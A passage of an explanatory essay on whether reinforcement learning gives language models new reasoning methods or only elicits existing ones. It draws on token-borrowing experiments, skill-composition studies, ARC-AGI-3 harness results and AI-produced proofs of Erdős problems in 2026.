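| Same opening, plus the base model's own favourite token wherever the models disagreed | 14.74% | 51% |
| The RL model's token wherever the models disagreed | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| RL model alone | 19.32% | 100% |

The sharpened sampling is a variant of Karan and Du's method. On the AIME, their original version did no better than ordinary sampling and left more answers without a final result (22.4% compared with 12.2%). It did help on MATH-500, but across three pairs of models it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain, much less than in Karan and Du's experiments. One reason is that Zhang and colleagues compared it with sampling at a moderately low temperature, which already improves on plain sampling. They also limited answers to 8,192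 tokens, and sharpened sampling might do better on the AIME with a higher limit.

The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so a 4% share amounts to about 250 borrowed tokens per answer. Each borrowed token also becomes part of the text that the base model continues. On its own, the base model wrote answers about half as long.

The RL model nearly always starts the same way, and all 1,920 of the combined answers began with "Alright". The word contains no mathematics, so its effect must come from something the base model already had. Perhaps the model associates it with text in which people work through problems patiently. The 35% figure is only a rough estimate, however. Extending the opening to "Alright, I" lowered accuracy to 11.61%, and the base model's score varied from about 8.2% to 10.3% across repeated tests.

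The RL model's later choices added another 5.2 percentage points, more than half of the total gain, and are harder to explain as a change of habit. The RL model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, while the base model writes it 0.3 times. Zhang and colleagues tried to imitate this with a fixed rule that inserted "Wait" where the RL model often used it, but accuracy fell to 4.48%. When they forced the word after an "Alright" opening, accuracy fell to 0.26%.

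The word "Wait" helps when it appears in the right place. In one answer, the base model had added 404 and 405 to get 809 and was about to go on when a "Wait" from the RL model led to a check for double counting. But opening and pause words made up only about 2% of the tokens borrowed from the RL model in the successful answers that the researchers examined. Three quarters were ordinary content words, which often changed only the wording.

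These results don't fully fit either view. The base model wrote 96% of the text, including most of the calculations, so it must already have had most of the skills needed. But it did not reliably make the right choice at the points that mattered, and when the researchers used its most probable token there, most of the gain from reinforcement learning disappeared. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may improve a model's ability to detect when its reasoning has gone wrong, which would give it better control over that reasoning.

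The researchers also repeated the comparison with many more attempts:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.26% | 19.77% | 18.98% |
| 16 | 31.02% | 39.41% | 41.69% |
| 64 | 43.29% | 51.85% | 54.73% |
| 256 | 61.64% | 61.40% | 67.50% |

The first two columns follow the pattern Yue and colleagues reported. The combination does better than the RL model at 256 attempts, although its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model useful decisions but also made its answers less varied, and it seems possible to keep the decisions without losing as much variety. The test graded only final answers, so some of the successes at 256 attempts were probably guesses.

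Developers can also reduce the loss of variety during training. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) gave a model extra reward for attempts whose internal representations differed from those of the others in the group. With this bonus, the model no longer fell behind its starting version at large k. On the 2024 AIME, it needed 80 attempts to match what a model trained with ordinary GRPO achieved with 256. The narrowing is therefore a feature of common training methods, and Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods.

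### Problems with no successes to reinforce

The best evidence for acquisition would be a problem that a model never solves before reinforcement learning and reliably solves afterwards. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) set out to create one in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They started with Manufactoria, a 2010 online game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape each robot carries, and invented a written notation for it. Each node in a program removes a colour from the front of the tape or adds one at the end, then sends the robot on. For example, a program that accepts every red-and-blue tape with a red somewhere before a blue needs one node that removes colours until it finds a red, and a second that then removes colours until it finds a blue.

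In the main experiment, the model had to write programs that detect longer patterns, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The starting model, with 4 billion weights, solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. Because it failed all 12,800 attempts, its true success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000.

Ordinary GRPO training made no progress because there were no successes to reinforce. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. The model improved somewhat but soon stalled, with hardly any fully correct programs. From this point, they rewarded only fully correct programs. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then suddenly rose to almost 100%. The delay resembles grokking in the modular adders.

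This is hard to explain as the model merely using an existing solution more often. Partial credit gave higher rewards to programs that were closer to working, but it did not show the model a working program. The evidence for novelty is weaker. The researchers invented the notation, so the model could not have seen it in pretraining, but recognising a pattern by moving through a series of states is a standard topic in computer science. The model may have learned to express a textbook method in an unfamiliar notation. The starting model had also already been trained to follow instructions, so the experiment does not show what a base model could have done.

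On a harder family of Manufactoria problems, the model never produced a correct program, even with partial credit. In another experiment, the researchers replaced partial credit with practice on other puzzles. Puzzles about matching patterns prepared the model for the main task, but equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not. The model seems to have needed practice in a related skill.

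Sun and colleagues also cite *ProRL*, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and others, as evidence for acquisition. *ProRL* used unusually long reinforcement learning and reported that the model's range expanded on tasks where the base model did poorly, particularly two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. Sun and colleagues note that such evidence often comes from training on large mixtures of tasks, which makes it hard to tell how a model found a new strategy.

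### Combining skills

A model could also learn something new by combining skills it already has. Suppose it can reverse a word and can double a word's first letter. Reversing "cat" and then doubling the first letter gives "ttac", but the other order gives "tacc". A model may do each operation correctly on its own and still fail to apply one to the result of the other.

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this with artificial functions that change strings of characters. The models first learned the individual functions, then trained on combinations of them with reinforcement learning. Afterwards they could solve new combinations, including chains of more than two functions, which had not appeared in that training. The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model could already perform the basic operations there. Further training in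 next-token prediction on the same data had neither effect, so the extra examples alone cannot explain the gain. According to a comment posted with the paper, the RL model's lead at large k may shrink on easy problems but grows on difficult ones. If reinforcement learning only made existing solutions more frequent, the base model should catch up on both.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. The model had to solve chains of three to five problems in a kind of modular arithmetic, using each result in the next problem. Reinforcement learning helped only if the model had already trained on examples of two-part chains. Without these examples, the model did not improve at all, even though it could solve the individual problems.

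The length of the chains may explain the difference. Suppose a model correctly passes a result from one part to the next only 5% of the time. A two-part chain then succeeds about once in 20 attempts, which gives training enough successes to reinforce. A five-part chain requires four such steps and succeeds about once in 160,000 attempts, so the model would almost never earn a reward. Yuan and colleagues' training apparently included the short chains, while the training in *Select and Improve* started with three-part chains.

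Whether a model learns to combine skills also depends on the type of problem. In *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier benchmark by some of the researchers behind *RL Grokking Recipe*, models learned individual mathematical skills well, often scoring above 69%, but usually failed when a problem required two of them together. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, a model trained separately on simulations such as a ball in a rotating box and a ball under gravity then solved 60% to 70% of the problems in several new combinations, up from almost none. Sun and colleagues think combining is easier in programming because a model can join two pieces of code without inventing a new line of reasoning. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) concludes that developers should train models on tasks with several dependent steps. Doing so also improved the individual skills,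 whereas practising those skills separately may not teach a model to combine them.

Both benchmarks use categories based on Boden's three kinds of creativity: exploring, combining and transforming. Reinforcement learning helped with exploring, which meant harder versions of familiar problems, and sometimes with combining. Success remained close to zero on transforming, which meant problems that required a different kind of solution. One such problem involves a ball whose starting position and speed make it repeat the same path forever.

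### When a model already has a method

The dispute depends partly on how often a model has to succeed before it counts as having a method. Yue and colleagues found correct solutions to the hardest AIME problems by searching through 2,048 attempts. They acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even randomly chosen tokens would eventually form a correct solution. Conversely, a model that fails 128 times may still be able to solve the problem. The same difficulty affects safety tests for dangerous capabilities.

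Pass@k also requires someone else to recognise the correct answer. On the 2024 AIME, Zhang and colleagues' base model got the right answer at least once in 16 attempts for 36.7% of the problems, but its most frequent answer was right for only 16.7%. The RL model's single attempts were right 23.1% of the time. A solution that turns up once in 2,048 attempts is too unreliable to count as a method, though it is evidence that the model has the parts of one.

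The same improvement can look like elicitation on a short problem and acquisition on a long one. Suppose a base model gets each step of a solution right half the time, and reinforcement learning raises this to 95%. On a 10-step problem, the base model succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, so it has a 22% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. The RL model succeeds 60% of the time. On a 40-step problem, the base model succeeds about once in a trillion attempts, too rarely for any realistic experiment to detect, while the RL model still succeeds 13% of the time. In both cases, reinforcement learning made the model more reliable at steps the base model could already do.

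Many of the results are therefore compatible. Yue and colleagues can be right that ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, even if partial credit can lead a model to solutions it practically never found before, as Sun and colleagues report. Karan and Du's sampling can come close to reinforcement learning on moderately difficult problems and still fail on the AIME. Yuan and colleagues' findings are harder to reconcile with those of *Select and Improve*, and a test that varied only the length of the chains in training would help explain why they differ.

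It is less clear how far these findings apply to the largest commercial models. The elicitation experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. In Du and colleagues' study, training mostly changed format at first, but longer training also brought some improvement in mathematics. Developers who use far more reinforcement learning may help models acquire more new abilities, especially if they reward partial progress and begin with tasks short enough for the model to solve occasionally.

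## Tests with unfamiliar tasks

Outsiders cannot inspect the weights of the largest commercial models, and they seldom know what the models were trained on. They can still test a model on a task that is unlikely to have been in its training data. Success is evidence of a method only if the testers can rule out simpler explanations.

### What a test has to rule out

A model may have seen a test's answers in training, so the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI, keeps its official test puzzles secret. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 wrote of "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while solving a puzzle. These are the benchmark's own colour codes, but the prompt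 mentioned neither the codes nor the benchmark. The foundation takes this as a strong sign that the model had trained on ARC material. It also believes that secrecy was not enough because training, by accident or design, had covered the range of possible puzzles so densely that a secret one was no longer really new. A model can generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, and be trained on the solutions that pass an automatic check.

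The prompt may also reveal part of the method. *DiG-bench* (2026) tests whether models can discover the rules of text-based games. In one game, Gemini cleared 7 of 8 levels when the researchers supplied the rules and 2 of 8 when it had to discover them. A test that supplies the rules mostly measures how well a model can follow them.

A partial hint can replace a lot of work. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, considers a program that looks for a secret string of n binary digits by trying every possibility. If a hint reveals the first λ digits, at most 2^(n−λ) possibilities remain. A 20-digit string takes up to about a million tries without a hint, but at most 1,024 if the hint reveals the first half.

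A harness can also improve a model's score. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for three of its public games and then tried them on the others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one in a variant of one game, but 0.0% either way in another. Neither game was among the three the researchers had worked on, so the harness did carry over to one unseen game. The foundation nevertheless concludes that harness scores do not carry over to unseen games. A fairer conclusion is that nobody could know in advance where the harness would help.

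To show how little a high score can mean, the foundation also released a harness that scores 100% on all of the foundation's public games by replaying human moves. Sunehag calls a test *sound* if everything that passes it also meets the intended goal. The harness passes without working out how an unfamiliar game works, so the public games are not a sound test of that ability.

Brute-force search is another way to succeed without understanding a problem. The winner of a 2020 competition on the first ARC benchmark solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by searching through programs assembled from hand-written operations. Testers can guard against this by limiting the number of guesses or penalizing each one.

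### Skill and the acquisition of skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced the first ARC benchmark, François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not by how skilled it is at a particular task. A developer can produce great skill at one task by writing enough rules or supplying enough training data, so that skill alone is weak evidence of how the system would handle a different task. Deep Blue, for example, played chess better than any person but could not have learned draughts.

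Chollet's strictest standard, which he calls *developer-aware generalisation*, concerns situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before. The developer matters because developers can prepare a system for situations they foresee. If the engineers of a driving system expect snow and add snowy roads to its training data, its success in snow partly reflects their foresight, even on roads that were not in the data. Of the four conditions, this standard combines generality with a strict version of novelty.

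This standard is hard to apply to a famous benchmark. By the time a new model is tested, its developer has known the format for months and may have trained it on imitations of the tasks. The foundation says its official leaderboard discounts such preparation "to the extent possible", but it can't see what developers do internally.

### Changed rules and new combinations

Changing a rule can make a familiar task unfamiliar. In base nine, for example, the number after 8 is written 10, so 35 + 47 is 83 instead of 82. The sum 5 + 7 is one nine with 3 left over, so the solver writes 3 and carries 1, and then 3 + 4 + 1 = 8. This is the school routine, except that columns carry at nine instead of ten, so someone who knows the routine as a general method needs to change only one number. A system that relies on a memorised table of base-ten sums, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to, cannot adapt so easily.

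A large drop in accuracy after such a change suggests that the system's procedure was tied to the familiar rule, provided the system understood the new one. Testers can check its understanding by asking it to count past 8 in base nine. A good result is harder to interpret, because textbooks also explain base nine and developers can train models on altered versions of common tasks. The test is therefore better at exposing heuristics than at showing that a method is novel.

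Another approach is to sort problems by how far they are from what the model has practised. The mathematics benchmark *OMEGA* uses three categories based on Boden's exploring, combining and transforming. Suppose a model has learned to add up lists of numbers. Adding a longer list requires exploring. Adding a list whose entries must first be worked out from word problems requires combining. Adding all the whole numbers from 1 to a trillion requires transforming, because the model needs a different method, such as pairing the first number with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. These categories depend on what the model already knows. The pairing method is in many textbooks, so a model trained on them could use it without any transformation. *OMEGA* could control for this by training models on chosen skills, but outsiders cannot do so with a finished commercial model.

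Testers can avoid this by teaching the skills in the prompt. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, using an earlier test suite with made-up notation for simple operations on words. An asterisk in front means "replace each word with its opposite", so "* Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand". A hash sign at the end means "swap the words", so "Sad Less #" becomes "Less Sad". The model sees examples of each operation, usually with a few examples of both together, and then gets a new item such as "* Rich Humble #", for which the correct answer is "Proud Poor".

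They tested 12 openly available models on nine tasks of this kind. More examples of the combined task helped, as expected, but more examples of the single operations usually made the models worse. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples per operation rose from 2 to 30. The models often matched the new item to one kind of example by its symbols and carried out only that operation. Accuracy improved when the researchers rewrote the single examples as combined ones with a step missing, but this meant that people had done part of the work of combining the skills. All of these models are old by 2026 standards, so the experiment is more useful for its design than for its results. The design controls what the model has learned about the notation and how much help it gets.

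### Games without instructions

The third ARC benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and replaces static puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo action and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, and the model's prompt contains little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." In one public game, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols, but first has to discover that there is a maze, which object it controls and that the patrols are dangerous.

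The designers tried to make the games depend on as little prior knowledge as possible. Players need a basic sense of objects, space, simple physics and other agents, but the games contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones, and the designers deliberately gave them different mechanics.

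To prevent success by luck, the designers aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts, with exceptions for the introductory ones. They also score players by the number of moves. If a strong but representative human player needs h moves for a level and the model needs a, the level's score is essentially

S = (h / a)²

A model that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the fifth 5/15. A model that completes only the first three levels, taking twice as many moves as the person on each, scores 6/15 × 25% = 10% for the game.

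At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, according to the April 2026 version of the foundation's paper. This score is not the percentage of games it beat. A model that played only the first level of every five-level game as efficiently as a person would have scored 6.7%, so Opus 4.6 did poorly even on levels designed as tutorials.

The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed every level. The foundation used this as its condition for keeping a game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

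*DiG-bench* raises the possibility that the early models had trouble reading the grids as well as finding the rules. Its researchers wrote five text games that imitate the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 0.40% on the semi-private games, but it cleared every level of all five imitations without being told the rules. The comparison is loose, because the public games are easier than the hidden ones and some of their spatial logic has no exact equivalent in text. The foundation disputes this explanation because models can solve some of the original games with the right harness. But a harness may also help a model read the grid, so this doesn't rule out trouble with the grids.

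### From 0.5% to 99.9%

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed near zero during the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Scores rose quickly in the summer, and on 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% for that model, after a short test at only one of its reasoning settings. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model on the semi-private games, 62.7% and 99.9%, which differed because of the harness.

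ARC Prize's *Standard harness* gives every company's model the same simple interface. Between moves, the model keeps only any notes it writes in its visible reply. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses features that the model's own company designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests. When the conversation grows too long, it also condenses the earlier part, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

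OpenAI had argued for these settings in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official test. Its staff found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so that the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, and it used the easier public games. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that official scores leave out provider-specific settings so that the comparison is fair. Its later test of Astra nevertheless supports OpenAI's main point:

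| Reasoning effort | Astra, Standard harness | Astra, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The 99.9% is the best of six similar results, so the small differences within that column probably mean little.

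The low score at low effort in the Standard harness is odd. Perhaps a model with reasoning switched off works through more of the problem in its visible reply, which the harness carries forward, while a model at low effort does more of that work in hidden reasoning, which the harness doesn't keep. ARC Prize does not test this explanation or report the separate effects of preserved reasoning and compaction. The 96.7% score with no reasoning effort suggests that access to the earlier conversation matters a great deal by itself.

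With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96.0% of levels, and on average it used 51.7% fewer moves per level. ARC Prize found that frontier models generally play with roughly human efficiency once they have understood how a game works. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. The pattern in the models' play is easier to explain if a model has found the rules than if it has collected many small tricks, which would probably improve its play more gradually.

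It is unclear how new the games were to Astra. The foundation acknowledges a small risk that the semi-private games could leak, because testers send them to the companies' servers. A leak of answers would not easily explain the gap between the harnesses, though, since both tests used the same weights. OpenAI could also have trained Astra on similar games in the roughly five months after the benchmark's launch, and no outsider can rule that out. Such training would weaken the claim that Astra had met Chollet's standard, but Astra would still have had to work out the rules of each new game.

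### Where Astra's method resides

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports objections that Astra's score relied on a proprietary harness and heavy prompt optimisation. ARC Prize's account of the adapter mentions only ways of keeping the context, not tuned prompts. The harness objection matters for ranking companies, but a model's method can still be its own even if it depends on memory that the harness provides.

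Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, developed a vocabulary for systems in general that is useful for this problem. Before asking what a system can do, he draws a *system boundary* that specifies which parts belong to it. If the boundary includes only the model, text that a harness passes to the model counts as outside input. If it also includes the harness, the same text may be a product of the system's own earlier work.

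He then asks what the system can achieve with a limited amount of work. He calls this its *grasp*:

G(λ, w) = { q : W(q, λ) ≤ w }

Here q is a level of performance, λ is the amount of extra information the system may receive about the task, and w is the most work it may do. W(q, λ) is the least work it needs to reach level q with that much information. Its grasp is therefore the set of levels it can reach with at most w work. A system with a poor grasp may still succeed by doing a lot of work, which Sunehag calls *grind*.

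One of his examples shows why the work limit matters. In a long row of lights, each light is on (1) or off (0). At every step, each light changes to the sum of its own value and its right neighbour's, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. A program can find the state of a light after 1,024 steps by simulating every step, which takes 524,800 updates. There is also a shortcut. After two steps, a light's value is the sum of its own starting value and that of the light two places to its right, because the light between them is counted twice and cancels out. The lights in between cancel out in the same way whenever the number of steps is a power of two. For 1,024 steps, a program can therefore add the starting values of the light and the one 1,024 places to its right. Both programs are always correct, so both would pass a test that had no work limit.

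By this measure, reinforcement learning can improve a model's grasp even if it only makes existing solutions more frequent, because the model then needs fewer attempts to find one.

Applied to Astra, a narrow boundary makes the 62.7% look like the model's own score and the rest look like help. This is a little misleading, because even the Standard harness stores notes for the model. The adapter's help is also unusual, since it carries forward the record of play and what Astra's own reasoning produced, without supplying rules or strategies for the games. In *DiG-bench*, by contrast, researchers gave Gemini rules that it had failed to find. It seems more sensible to ask who produced the information than where the system stored it. By that criterion, the rules Astra found with the adapter are as much its own as those it found without the adapter.

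The adapter alone is not enough, either. With preserved reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored at least 96.7% on the harder ones. The comparison is rough because the tests used different software, but the gap is large. The ability to work out a new game must depend mainly on the weights, but the rules of a particular game are in the context that builds up during play. If that context were deleted, Astra could learn the game again, but it would have to start over.

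Astra needs fewer moves than the median human player but much more money, so whether it grasps these games better than people do depends on which measure is used. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if it covered the 55 semi-private games once, while the human testers received about $13 per game before bonuses.

Move counts also leave out the effort of planning, because the benchmark does not count reasoning or tool calls as moves. A player that has worked out the rules can therefore try thousands of plans in its own simulation and then play only the best one. It still has to understand the game well enough to simulate it, but it may plan entirely by brute-force search.

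### Procedures that a model writes for itself

Astra's notes are some of the most direct evidence about its procedures. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for changing the lengths of coloured mechanisms in a set order. In another it recorded the turn, its position, the direction it faced and that it was carrying nothing. ARC Prize describes this as an algebraic shorthand that the model made up as it went along. In July, Claude Opus 5 had also turned games into algebraic notation and formulated equations for reflections, which The Decoder reports researchers had not seen a model do before.

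These notes are better evidence of control than Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59. Haiku explained its answer after producing it, so the explanation's accuracy could not affect the answer. In the Standard harness, Astra passes conclusions to the next turn mainly through its notes, so a wrong rule or position in them is likely to lead to bad moves. But the notes may omit things that affected a decision, and nobody has traced how Astra uses them internally.

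Astra went further when it could write and run code. In PRO-LONG, a harness from another research team, it wrote its own tools for each game, including programs that read the board and searched for plans. For the maze with guards, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added one for combat and another for patrol movements. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. This meets much of the condition of control, because Astra wrote its procedure as code, checked it and extended it when the game became more complicated. ARC Prize cautions that these results reflect the model and its tools together, and that the human testers had no such tools.

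ARC Prize's analysis doesn't show whether these procedures would be useful on a later task. Astra wrote new tools for every game, and such tests normally prevent reuse. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), for instance, every run starts with a fresh agent and an empty workspace, and the agent may not use anything from earlier attempts at the same game. Testers need this rule to tell learning from remembering, but it also prevents them from measuring how well an agent reuses its earlier work, which matters most to someone who uses an agent every day.

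A test of reuse would give the same model a series of related but new problems under three conditions: with no instructions, with instructions it wrote after earlier problems, and with instructions written by people. Each condition would have the same work budget, and writing the model's own instructions would count toward it. Sunehag's definition of learning requires a similar comparison, because an earlier product counts as learning only if the system keeps it and then needs less work than an otherwise identical system without it. Astra's notes and tools show that it can write procedures for itself, but ARC Prize made no such comparison, so they don't show that those procedures work as well as ones written by people.

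Adding human-written code to a model does not always help. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one entry in the foundation's 2026 competition used the open model GPT-OSS-120B with a good deal of additional code, but had its best run with all of that code switched off. The entrant also found that results on the public games did not reliably predict the score on the hidden ones. Procedures that a model writes for itself could have the same problem, since a tool that works well on the problems it was written for may be useless, or even harmful, on the next one.

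## Mathematical proofs and research results of 2026

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 knew how to solve their games, so a model could in principle have trained on the answers or on close imitations. Unsolved mathematical problems partly avoid this concern, because no training text can contain a proof that nobody has found. In 2026 AI systems settled several questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

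### What an open problem can show

Many of the early successes were on problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left thousands of questions in more than a thousand papers. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a public list of them. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto, now a student at Cambridge, posted an AI-generated proof of Problem 333 on Christmas morning 2025. He believed it was the first time a language model had solved an open Erdős problem on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in a 1977 paper. The model may have worked out the answer or remembered it, and we can't tell which from the proof alone.

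In January, a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 conjectures that Bloom had marked as open. With the help of its Gemini model, the team solved four and found that nine more had already been solved, though the solutions had been forgotten.

Even a solution that is certainly new may combine techniques that the training text described separately, and people may have steered the model towards it. Companies also have little reason to publish their failures, and without them readers cannot judge how often a system succeeds. Another DeepMind team did publish its failures in May, when it reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%) at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. At $300 per problem, the whole run would have cost about $106,000, or almost $12,000 per solution.

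Success also depended on the wording of the prompt. Barreto and his collaborator Liam Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they made the problems seem easier. This is elicitation, much like the opening word "Alright" in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

A model's "method" can mean either the argument in its proof or the way it searched for that argument. Mathematicians can examine the argument in full, but outsiders usually know very little about the search.

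### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly 1 apart among n points in the plane. Nine points in a line give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. In general, a line gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid about 2n.

Erdős found that a finer grid gives more pairs at distance 1. If neighbouring points are 1/5 apart, two points are at distance 1 when they are a steps apart horizontally and b steps apart vertically, with a² + b² = 25. Since 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², each point away from the edge is at distance 1 from 12 others. This counts each pair twice, so n points form about 6n pairs.

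To find the best spacing, one needs numbers that are the sum of two squares in many ways. The *Gaussian integers* make this easier. These are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes split into two factors there, for example 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Choosing one factor of each prime gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, and these correspond to the two ways of writing 65 as a sum of squares, 4² + 7² and 8² + 1². Every further prime of this kind doubles the number of combinations:

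| Number to split | Partners per point | Grid steps in a distance of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 2.2 |
| 5 × 13 = 65 | 16 | 8.1 |
| 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 | 32 | 33.2 |
| 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 = 32,045 | 64 | 179 |

The grid must be much wider than the number of steps in the last column, so each doubling requires far more points than the one before. With k primes, the number of partners grows like 2^k, while their product grows roughly like e^(k log k). A grid of n points therefore has room for about k = log n / log log n primes, which gives

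n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that nobody could do fundamentally better, so that no construction would keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, the proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. It replaces the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems from algebraic number theory, whose richer symmetries create many more differences of length 1. Every Gaussian integer has two coordinates, a and b, but numbers in the new systems need more and more coordinates as n grows. The points form a grid in many dimensions, which the construction then flattens onto the plane. In a simpler case, turning each point (a, b) of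 a two-dimensional grid into the number a + b√2 flattens that grid onto a line.

The construction works only if suitable number systems exist. The proof shows that they do, using infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory. Specialists in algebraic number theory already knew both well but had not expected them to matter for plane geometry.

According to Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), nine mathematicians who simplified the proof obtained a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and one of them, Will Sawin, later raised it to about 0.014. Even with Sawin's value, n^(1+δ) exceeds the plain grid's 2n only when there are more than 10²¹ points. The result still matters because the exponent stays above 1 however large n becomes. The true maximum is unknown, since the best upper limit, from 1984, is proportional to n^(4/3).

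### Original ideas or known tools

OpenAI quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar, who concluded that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, was more restrained in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. He said the model had not invented something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming, but "just executed like an amazing mathematician".

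The two statements are compatible because an idea can be original and ingenious without being fundamentally new. In Boden's terms, this proof is mostly an unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas. The tools were old, but nobody had successfully applied them to this problem. Erdős's construction already used the Gaussian integers, so trying other number systems was, in hindsight, a natural next step.

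Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician who helped assess the proof, believes people missed it because they thought the conjecture was true. She says the experts who gathered to study the answer would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. This can't be tested now that the answer is known. Noga Alon, a leading combinatorialist, believes every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem, so a lack of attention cannot be the whole explanation. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto instead emphasizes persistence, arguing that AI systems can explore difficult approaches for longer than people without getting overwhelmed.

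Wood also reported that the literature contained very similar ideas, which the model's proof did not credit. This weakens the case for novelty more than Bubeck's remark does, because the model may have learned part of the strategy from those papers, as well as the tools. The application still seems to be new, since none of the experts knew of an earlier proof.

People's influence on the proof is easier to assess. OpenAI says it gave a collection of Erdős problems to a general-purpose model, without special training in mathematics or a harness for searching proof strategies. OpenAI asked it whether the conjecture was true, and the model chose to look for a counterexample and use class field towers. The critic Gary Marcus nevertheless calls the proof AI-assisted. *Computational Complexity*, a blog on theoretical computer science, calls it AI-generated but grants that there may be a continuum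 between the two. On OpenAI's account, the argument meets the condition of origin, although people chose the problem, checked the proof and made it clearer.

Four mathematicians used techniques related to the model's argument to disprove another Erdős conjecture for real numbers. The conjecture, which remains open for whole numbers, said that a set of numbers must produce either many different sums or many different products. The model's method therefore has some generality, but people applied it to the new problem, so the result doesn't show much about whether the model could have done so by itself.

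The evidence on control is mixed. A written proof is a far better description of a method than Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition, because mathematicians can follow the steps and confirm that they lead to the result. However, when *Scientific American* reported the result, outside experts had seen only an edited version of the model's train of thought, not its original output, so nobody outside the company could check how many approaches the model had tried or why it dropped them.

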